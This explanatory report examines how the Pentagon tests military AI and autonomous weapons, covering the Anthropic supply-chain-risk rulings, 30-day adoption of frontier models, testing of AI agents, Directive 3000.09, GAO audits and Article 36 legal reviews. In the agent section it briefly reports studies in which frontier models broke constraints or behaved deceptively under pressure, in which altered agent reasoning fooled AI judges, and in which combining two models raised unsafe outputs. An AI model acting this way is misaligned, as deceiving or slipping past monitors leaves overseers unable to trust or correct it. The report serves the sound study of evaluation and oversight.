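Neither side's position states a purpose that the model could be tested against. "Any lawful use" covers uses that the model may do badly. It would be lawful, for example, to guard a depot with a turret that misses half the drones. Anthropic's two exclusions leave thousands of other uses, apparently including ranking targets for people to review, and provide no evidence of how well the model does them.

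### The rulings up to late 2026

Anthropic did not give way by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had denied the company due process. Officials had earlier claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, but they backed away from this claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. This concession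 is the most important part of the case for testers, because it means the Pentagon would need to test Claude's replacements as much as it had needed to test Claude.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited past refusals, although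 Anthropic had since resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier that is open about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of danger the law was meant to cover (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI tools' unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model, but every supplier's language models are unpredictable, so the case for excluding one supplier depends mostly on the government's distrust of it.

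Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse expected the full court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Michael said in November that the department was not using it for "war activities".

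Both cases are about whether the government may exclude a supplier, so neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon or for the targeting work it had already done.

### What testing fits into 30 days

In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy that requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. Trump reinforced this in a memorandum on 5 June, and also ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology. By then the Pentagon had increased the number of suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks.

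There is a reasonable case for a short deadline. Companies update these models every few months, while a security authorisation for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. A staff that waited that long would get a model several versions out of date. An older model is not necessarily safer, and an enemy might already be using the new one.

A month is enough for some of the CDAO's four levels of testing. Demonstrating that the model alone is 99.9% reliable takes 2,995 questions with no mistakes, and a computer can run that many stored questions overnight. Engineers could then spend a few days connecting the model to the headquarters' databases and repeating the questions.

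Tests with users take longer. Suppose 12 analysts each work through 50 old cases in a week, 600 in total. Each analyst has habits that affect all 50 results, so the cases are not independent. If the correlation is 0.1, the divisor from the drone-video example is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 600 cases are equivalent to about 102 independent ones. With no mistakes, they demonstrate a reliability of about 97%, which is a useful result for a week's work but much weaker than 600 independent cases would give.

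The remaining week is too short for representative missions. The exercise at Fort Irwin lasted ten days, and its evaluators were still working on the results nearly two weeks later. Planning alone would take many times longer than a week.

Even the overnight test depends on work done before the model came out. If the staff start on day 1 by asking what they want the model for, they will probably spend the month collecting cases and arguing about the right answers. Those cases depend on the task rather than the model, so an organisation can prepare them in advance. If it had 50 good test sets ready that it had never shown to the suppliers, it could learn a great deal about any new model in 30 days.

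The Pentagon does not seem to be in that position. War on the Rocks argues that it relies on suppliers' own benchmarks and cannot independently test these models at the scale it needs. The CDAO office responsible for assurance began building clearer test processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff. Even an honest supplier benchmark may consist of questions that have little to do with finding launchers in a particular district. War on the Rocks also argues that skipping the tests may slow adoption, because operators stop trusting a model whose failures surprise them and then work around it.

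### AI agents and the assumptions behind test methods

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools and a memory, with software that lets it take many steps towards a goal without asking a person at each one. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

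Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how far existing methods could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 test practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They checked each practice for assumptions about the system under test and found eight in total.

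They then compared the eight assumptions with seven properties of agents. An agent may keep a memory between sessions, change its priorities, gain new tools after deployment, put together actions nobody listed, choose its own sources of information, vary more with each step, and delegate work to other agents. Richard and colleagues conclude that these properties weaken all eight. The table's examples are adapted from their fictional scenarios.

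| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It combines its tools into new actions | Two orders each move one unit, but one of them leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses what to look up | An agent tracking ships consults different radars in each trial |
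| The system's connections are fixed | New tools and agents join later | An ally connects its own system during an operation |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Early differences carry through later steps | Two staffs with the same inputs get different plans |
| Results hold until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same | A new watch officer inherits old guesses mixed with observations |
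| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities | Testers can't tell a response to new intelligence from a misreading of orders |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other free text | A supply plan and a strike plan are each sound but assume different dates |
| A person can supervise it | It works faster than people can check | An officer approves every change as it arrives |

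Some of these assumptions are easier to restore than others. Engineers can keep the list of tools and connections constant if they accept a less flexible system. They could also wipe the agent's memory after every watch, but then it could not maintain a picture of the sea from one watch to the next, which was the reason for having the agent.

When an agent's results vary between runs, testers mostly need more trials. Suppose an agent chooses the right launcher in 80% of runs. It might be right every time on 80% of cases and wrong every time on the rest, or it might be right in 80% of runs on every case. Running each case once can't distinguish these, but running it ten times usually can. If the mistakes are random, taking the majority answer from five runs would raise the agent's accuracy to about 94%, but this wouldn't help if the agent always gets the same cases wrong.

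Small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it completes 20 steps correctly in 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). The real figure may be higher because agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, or lower because an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Testers therefore have to examine the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

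Richard and colleagues reached their conclusions by reasoning and did not test an agent. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. They also excluded models that answer single questions and keep no memory. Many of the agent problems did not arise if Claude ranked Iranian targets in that way, but most did if it searched for its own sources and carried its conclusions from one session to the next.

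Recent experiments on agents and the models behind them give some support to the study's reasoning, though most have nothing to do with warfare. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), whom Richard and colleagues cite, found that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In benchmarks by M. Q. Li and colleagues (2026), many frontier models broke their constraints or behaved deceptively over several steps when under pressure to achieve a result. Newer generations were not reliably safer, which counts against a policy of adopting each new model within a month. None of these results gives an error rate for targeting.

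Automated marking can mislead as well. Testers often use one language model to judge another's work because people would take too long to read thousands of records. But Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. A programme with 30 days will be tempted to rely on such judges, so it should first compare their verdicts with officers' verdicts on a few hundred cases.

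### Approving each use instead of each model

Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrow claims. A programme would claim that an agent can do one specific job under stated conditions, rather than that the model is reliable. They call the job and its conditions a bounded mission envelope. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself and then test it in a sample of those conditions. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because an enemy may deliberately try to deceive the agent.

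For a headquarters, this would mean approving a model for a specific use. The approval would name the task, such as listing launchers in one district, along with the model version, the databases, the people who check the output and the errors they can tolerate. It would have an owner and an expiry date, and would lapse early if anything it named changed. The same model might be approved to summarise reports but not to rank targets.

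Software can enforce part of this, as run-time assurance did on the X-62A. A separate program can check each action before the agent takes it, and block any message to a weapon or any target within 500 metres of a listed hospital. It can't check whether an attack is worth the harm to civilians, because nobody can write that as a simple rule. The military would have to enforce the limits. Anthropic's limits were only a term in a contract, and the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

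The Pentagon could approve a model separately for each use even if its contract allowed any lawful use. It could forbid its staff to rely on the model for a task until someone had tested the model on that task. This would turn part of the dispute over autonomous weapons into a question about evidence, but it would not settle who should judge the evidence or whether a company may refuse a use for which its model works well.

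The main objection to testing every model for every use is the amount of work. Suppose the Pentagon has 25 important uses and eight suppliers, each of which releases three models a year. It would need 600 approvals a year, which at two weeks each would occupy 25 teams full-time. If it chose two suppliers for each use, it would need 150 approvals and six or seven teams. If only five of the uses could get somebody killed, and the others needed just an overnight run of stored questions, little more than one team could do the two-week tests. These numbers are invented, but the amount of work probably depends mostly on how many models the Pentagon wants for each use.

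Requiring approval for each new use also makes it harder for people to discover good uses by trying things, as Ukrainian soldiers did with Delta. If an analyst must wait two weeks for approval to ask a new question, the model loses much of its value, and the analyst may ask without approval. A programme could let staff experiment freely with old data and require approval only when the answer will affect a real operation. It would still have to check whether a tool approved to summarise reports is gradually being used to decide which reports matter.

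Separately approved uses can also fail in combination. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when they attacked either of two models alone, and 43% of the time when they used the two together. The models are old and the attacker was deliberately combining them, so we can infer little from the figure about a headquarters in 2026. But if the summary from one approved agent becomes the input to another that ranks targets, the staff have created a new use, and they need to test the two agents together.

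## American rules on testing autonomous weapons, and how they are followed

American policy on autonomous weapons already includes the idea of approving a system only for a stated use. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. They set a demanding standard for testing, but since 2025 the Pentagon has cut some of the staff who apply that standard and made its own testing rules easier to waive.

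### What the directive expects tests to show

Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably applies to Claude's work on target lists for the Iran campaign, since planning software used at a headquarters isn't itself a weapon.

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The depot turret's trial in clear daylight on the manufacturer's range would fall well short. Even a trial beside the estuary, with its gulls and friendly drones, would need an opposing team that could change its methods after each attack.

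A weapon must also finish each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. If an attack drone is allowed to search a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes, testers have to create missions in which it cannot succeed, for example by hiding the target until the time runs out, and then check whether it stops. They should also cut the radio link, because the drone then can't get operator input and has to stop by itself.

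The Department of Defense directive defines failure broadly. It includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". By this definition, the Patriot system failed when it shot down the Tornado, even though its computer had applied its rules correctly. Testers therefore have to include the crew in their tests. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

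The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence". Before fielding, officials must check that the tests were proportionate to the harm an unintended engagement could do, so a turret beside a helicopter route needs stronger evidence than one in an empty desert. Each programme must work out how many trials that takes and how many errors are too many. Some flexibility is necessary because no single error rate would suit both a depot turret and a long-range attack drone, but that flexibility also lets an office in a hurry claim sufficient confidence after very few trials.

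After a weapon enters service, the programme must still collect data as the Pentagon's operational testing office directs, and check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Changing how a weapon moves between its operating states may require a new operational test of the whole system. For example, the turret's states might be searching, tracking, waiting for the guard and firing. If engineers let it go straight from tracking to firing, testers might have to repeat the full trial.

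These rules suit conventional software better than learned software. Retraining the turret's network can make it miss drones it used to catch, without changing its operating states or safety features. The directive's rules on later changes focus mainly on unintended engagements and interference by outsiders, so a programme could follow them closely and still not notice this decline. The directive does require tests of whether engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data.

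### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding.

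Before development, the officials check that the programme has plans for realistic tests that include possible enemy action. Before fielding, they check the test results and confirm that somebody will watch for changes in the environment, the input data and the way troops use the weapon.

The directive exempts weapons that attack only the targets an operator has selected. It also exempts weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them. The exemption depends on how the army uses the weapon, as the turret illustrates:

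| Use of the turret | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A guard decides whether to fire at each marked drone | No | An operator selects every target |
| The network fires at drones attacking the depot, and a guard can stop it | No | It is supervised local defence of a base with people |
| The network fires, and nobody can stop it | Yes | It has no supervising operator |
| The network fires at people near the fence | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment |
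| The network guides an interceptor that hunts drones 20 km away | Yes | It is no longer local defence |

In the second row, the network takes over the decision that the guard makes in the first. This is a large change, but no senior official has to approve it. The programme must record why the exemption applies and still test the turret.

A Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt from review by senior officials when it defends a base. In Hawley's account, a Patriot in that mode killed Nathan White in 2003. The exemption makes sense because incoming missiles may not leave time for a person to approve each shot. But a weapon's defensive role is poor evidence that it can tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so senior officials may never examine some weapons that are prone to confusing them.

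An approval covers a weapon for a particular purpose. A modified version needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This list closely resembles the statement of purpose that testers need. If the troop-carrier software from the worked example were part of an autonomous weapon, moving it from autumn fields to deep snow could require a new approval. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining a network overnight would count.

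When there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate testing requirements, so a programme that gets a waiver still has to test. Exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so the Army can try a new autonomous weapon at a base such as Fort Irwin without the second approval.

### One programme from mission need to monitoring

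The directive sets the standard, and the Department of Defense gives procedures for operational testing in Manual 5000.101. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore doesn't cover the X-62A's learned pilots or Claude, but it is meant for models like the turret's network.

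The army begins with the need to protect the depot. Two guidebooks that the Pentagon published in 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, offer advice on developmental testing, but programmes do not have to follow it. After checking, as the guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises, that they have suitable data and can test each requirement, the staff might write:

- From dawn until an hour after sunset, with gulls present, mark 9 in 10 quadcopters that come within 600 metres.
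- Raise no more than four false alarms an evening.
- Mark no more than 1 in 100 of the unit's own drones.
- Fire only over the estuary, and only within ten seconds of the guard's command.

The last line applies the directive's limits on time and area. A simple program separate from the network could enforce it, as run-time assurance did on the X-62A.

The manual tells testers to work with the programme manager on the contract, so that it gives them access to the training data, the trained model and the developers' methods. Without this access, testers can't tell whether their test images, such as pictures of gulls, are new to the network or copies of ones used to train it. If the contract doesn't require access, the manufacturer can later refuse it or charge extra for it.

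The test plan must state which data are real and which are synthetic, how the test data differ from the training data, and when the developers retrain the model. If they retrain it during the trial, testers have to record which version produced which results. Otherwise they might combine scores from several versions and report the result as the performance of one.

Under the manual, the independent test set, which the developers never see, should also use existing planning scenarios. But a scenario written three years ago describes the enemy as it was then. The American military's requirement for the Skydio X2 drone, which was easily jammed, had the same weakness. The turret's testers would need recent footage of attacks, or an imaginative opposing team, to make up for this.

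During the operational test, testers evaluate the network inside the turret with ordinary guards at the screen. Engineers may have compressed the model to fit the turret's small computer, so the testers have to consider whether this changed its behaviour. They also measure how well the guards can predict what the turret will do, and whether the guards notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Patriot's crews lacked these abilities in 2003. Separate tests of how well the system survives attack must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data.

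Before fielding a weapon, the programme decides what will trigger new tests. For the turret, one trigger might be guards rejecting twice as many alerts in a week as they did in the trial. That could mean a new species of bird has arrived, or that the enemy has begun using decoys. Testers must support timely detection of such changes in the input data, as well as safeguards such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version of the software.

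Parts of the manual are optional. It says testers "must" evaluate the model as part of the weapon, but that evaluations "may" include tests of the model alone. Continuing to expand the independent test set is also optional. If the turret's programme skips this, its tests will include only the drones and birds from the year the programme began.

| Rule | Status | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
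| US law on operational testing | Law | Congress |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | The deputy secretary can waive senior reviews in urgent need |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding, with optional parts | The operational testing director can approve exceptions for programmes under the office's oversight |
| The 2025 guidebooks | Advice | Any programme |

The Pentagon wrote all of these except the law, so it can also rewrite them.

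### Fewer independent testers and easier waivers

The directive assigns much of the work of applying this standard to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office develops standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. It also approves the test plans for major programmes. After a weapon is fielded, the office sets standards for collecting data and helps decide when a changed weapon needs new tests.

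Hegseth cut this office's staff in May 2025. Learned software needs repeated testing, so each AI-enabled weapon the office oversees could take more of its time than a conventional one. A smaller office might still manage the work if it concentrated on the riskiest weapons and relied more on automated tests.

In January 2026 the Pentagon created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Most of the steps in the turret's programme come from the directive and the manual, so the board could probably waive them. The main statutory requirement for operational testing before full production applies to major programmes, and the programme for a cheap turret may not qualify as one.

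A waiver can be sensible, for example when an army has already tested the turret at one estuary and would gain little from repeating every test at a similar estuary ten miles away. Whether the waivers are sensible depends on who sits on the board and whether they have seen evidence from independent testers. If board members hear only from the programme office, they may not learn of differences between the sites, such as the kinds of birds found there.

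Congress could limit the board's power by writing some of the testing policy into law. In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but that is only an early step towards a law.

### The order to replace Directive 3000.09

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to reflect AI's rapidly changing capabilities. He gave the order in the same memorandum that reinforced the rule on adopting new models within 30 days. In it he also acknowledged the need to maintain oversight of autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

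The Pentagon had 90 days to issue the new directive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language account of a Bloomberg report. Counting from 5 June, the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the directive, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it will strengthen or weaken the testing requirements.

There are good reasons to update the 2023 version. A new version could define how much retraining counts as a substantial change, require testers to check for lost abilities as well as new dangers, and cover AI agents that acquire new tools after fielding. Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than overhaul them, because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

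The Pentagon revised its doctrine on targeting in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report. The new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

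If the Pentagon builds weapons that start attacks while a person watches, they will count as autonomous weapons under the 2023 directive, and those with an offensive role would need both senior approvals. More weapons could therefore need review under the new doctrine, unless the new directive widens the exemptions. The exemptions are among the first things to check in the new directive, along with any change to the requirement for tests against adaptive adversaries.

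### Counter-drone weapons and the risk of inaction

The turret is a counter-drone weapon, the class for which the Pentagon is most determined to shorten approvals. In late September 2026, after a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the buying and fielding of such weapons. The memorandum lets the forces reuse an approval for the same system and use.

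Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a revised version of the guidance dated 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The changes Vincent describes affect which lawyers handle reviews, not the reuse of approvals.

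Reusing approvals could save months of repeated work, but whether it is safe depends on what counts as the same use. If the use is defined as "shooting down small drones over a base", an approval from an inland depot would cover the estuary, and the turret would be deployed there without any evidence of how it responds to gulls. Reuse is much safer if the definition includes the environment, other aircraft and expected enemy countermeasures, as the directive's rule on modified weapons does.

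A short local check, such as ten labelled approaches on separate days, would help in either case. It would reliably catch only a collapse in accuracy, but it would take a unit less than two weeks and need no new senior approval.

Hegseth is right that waiting can do harm. Suppose one enemy drone attacks the depot each week, and further tests of the turret would take eight weeks. If the turret would stop 70% of attacks, waiting would let through five or six drones that the turret would have stopped. One of them might destroy a fuel store.

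If the unit's own drones made 40 flights a day past the turret, and the untested turret fired at 1 in 100 of them, it would fire at about 22 friendly drones in the same eight weeks. The depot's commander might still install it at once, since small reconnaissance drones can cost much less than fuel stores. But the commander might wait if a low-flying helicopter sometimes used the same route.

Vincent describes a requirement to report the cost of delay, but no matching requirement to report the risk of fielding a weapon too soon. An officer who must explain every delay but not an early approval has a strong incentive to approve, so the record should include figures for both.

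### What the October 2026 audit found

The best public evidence on how programmes apply the Pentagon's AI guidelines comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, reviews "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum sets out this approach in six tenets, covering areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

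GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon, each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by the broadcaster NPR, gives these results:

- Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said its requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
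- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

GAO's survey shows that these problems exist in some projects, but not how common they are. It covered only ten projects, fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported as of February 2026, and GAO chose the projects instead of drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

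The first result may be good news, because almost any weapon carries some risk in combat, and a team that has identified its risks can test for them. The other four teams might have safer projects, or they might have looked less carefully for risks.

The meaning of the second result is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes it more strongly, as four projects in which no requirements matched the tenets. Such a project could still have good requirements for accuracy or reliability that nobody had linked to the tenets, or it could have no requirement for verification or monitoring, which would be a serious gap in a weapon.

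The uncertainty about monitoring is the most worrying of the three. A recognition model can lose accuracy without any change to its software, as Maven's did in snow in Ukraine, and a unit would find this out through monitoring. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, which could explain why their officials didn't know. But Manual 5000.101 requires a test strategy to include a monitoring plan, so officials on a programme that follows the manual should know well before deployment.

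Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a department instruction. The distinction is less clear for weapons, because the manual cites the 2021 memorandum in its instructions for testers to evaluate the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for putting responsible AI into practice.

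Military Times reports that 29 of that plan's 64 actions (45%) were incomplete as of April 2026. The count doesn't show whether any of the unfinished actions are vital to testing weapons, but a programme trying to follow the plan may find that some of the promised help isn't there.

As of February, the division that provides much of this help had filled only three of its 10 posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that four parts of the Pentagon had problems during this gap that a joint discussion could have eased, and that the council's job includes resolving inconsistent interpretations of the guidance. For example, two programmes could both claim to follow the same tenet even if one took "monitoring"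 to mean a daily check and the other took it to mean an annual report.

Most of the projects in the survey had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### The case for speed and the case for independence

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The war in Ukraine gives this argument for speed some support. If a drone is useful at the front for only about four weeks, a six-month test can't protect anyone, because the drone will be obsolete before the test ends. Keeping old equipment also carries risks, since soldiers may die for lack of a new weapon while it awaits approval.

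The strongest reply is that independent testing need not be slow. In a December 2025 audit, GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading technology companies that deliver complex products quickly. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the policies left out four of those practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, getting user feedback throughout, and using digital twins (virtual copies of a product that engineers can test alongside the real one) with the linked records that support them.

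GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help shape a programme's acquisition strategy from the start. For the turret, a tester could then ask about gulls before the army signed the contract. If testers first raise the question when the turret is nearly finished, the programme office will probably blame them for the delay.

Involving testers early may make them reluctant to fail a weapon they have spent years helping to design. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by having some testers work with the developers while others keep the independent test set and run the final trial.

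Independence also matters because the people who run a programme have reasons to want good results. The Army announced that it was ready to extend its new command network while its own evaluators were still analysing the Fort Irwin exercise. The officers involved may have been right about the network, but they could not have based the announcement on the finished analysis. An office outside the Army would have found it easier to recommend waiting.

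Independent testers can't help much unless they can delay a weapon or get the attention of someone who can. Before 2003, testers found that the Patriot missile system misclassified objects, and the Army did not fully fix the problem. Restoring the testing office's staff would therefore be of limited use if the waiver board could ignore their findings.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This is true of much testing, since a turret that mistakes gulls for drones is both unsafe and ineffective, but it is less true where a safeguard makes a weapon less effective. A turret that waits for the guard's command, for example, will sometimes fire too late. Nobody can determine by testing how many drones an army should let through to avoid shooting at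 a helicopter.

In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies might be putting the rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. The Pentagon could answer them with evidence by recording why the board excuses each weapon from a test, then comparing the number of serious faults that units find in excused and fully tested weapons in the first year. The comparison would be imperfect, because the board may choose simpler weapons to excuse. But if the excused weapons had more faults anyway, the Pentagon would know that it was waiving the wrong tests.

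## Legal review and international proposals for testing

The Pentagon can waive or rewrite most of its own testing rules, but most countries have a treaty duty to examine new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. States must carry out this legal review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon.

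Membership of the protocol does not reliably show which states review their weapons. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Ukraine's delegate told UN talks in September 2026 that some non-members have effective procedures while some members have none, according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

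### What reviewers need from testers

A legal reviewer judges a weapon by its normal or expected use. Soldiers could use almost any weapon unlawfully, for example by shooting a prisoner with a rifle, so the possibility of misuse doesn't make a weapon unlawful. The reviewer therefore needs to know the weapon's task, where the army will use it and what else will be there. This is also most of what a tester needs to know.

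International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A legal reviewer examining a rifle can leave most of these judgements to the soldier who will see the target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that when a weapon selects its own targets, the operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when or where. Much of the judgement must then be made before launch, and it depends on test results.

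The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. An army can hardly anticipate those effects outside the weapon's operating envelope.

### Soldiers and civilians in a town

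A reviewer might have to decide whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians in a town. In a fictional example, an attack drone searches an area and strikes anyone its software marks as an enemy soldier. Testers try the software over an open field, where 500 people wear the enemy's uniform and carry rifles, and 500 wear ordinary clothes. It marks 475 of the soldiers (95%) and 5 of the civilians (1%), so 99% of the people it marks are soldiers.

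In the town, perhaps 20 of every 1,000 people are soldiers. With the same error rates, the software would mark 19 soldiers and about 10 civilians, so about a third of the people it marked would be civilians. This is the same base-rate effect that made most alerts about troop carriers false. For 99% of the people it marked to be soldiers, the software could wrongly mark only about 1 civilian in 5,000. Confirming that rate would take about 15,000 trials without a mistake.

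The error rates would probably also rise. Everyone in the field stood in full view, but in a town soldiers hide behind walls and civilians carry ladders, tripods and sometimes hunting rifles. If the software marked 70% of the soldiers and 5% of the civilians, 78% of the people it marked would be civilians.

A mock town with actors would make a better test. The software would have to complete 299 trials without a mistake to support a claim that it wrongly marks no more than 1 person in 100. A reviewer who wants that assurance separately for police officers, medics, children, people carrying tools and people with hunting rifles would need 1,495 such trials.

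Even then, whether someone is a soldier doesn't settle whether it is lawful to attack them. IHL protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, while civilians who join the fighting lose their protection for as long as they take part. The field trial included no wounded or surrendering soldiers, so it could not show how the software would treat them. A man lying beside a rifle might be a casualty or a sniper, and the two may look much the same on the drone's camera. Testers can measure how often the software gets such cases wrong, but more training won't fix the errors if the image lacks the information needed to tell the two apart.

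The reviewer could still use the field result to approve the weapon for narrower uses. Because Article 36 covers "some or all circumstances", a review can find a weapon lawful over trenches that civilians have left and unlawful over towns. Commanders would then have to be given those limits along with the weapon. Reviewers could choose which cases to examine by starting from scenarios like those that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, used in workshops during the September talks. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, each scenario describes a realistic operation and comes with legal questions.

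### When to reopen a review

Like a test result, a legal review's conclusion may no longer hold after a weapon is changed. Under the experts' December 2025 draft, states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant", which it thought invited permissive readings. The UK preferred "material", a term it said was more familiar in legal reviews. The chair used "material" throughout a revised draft on 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript.

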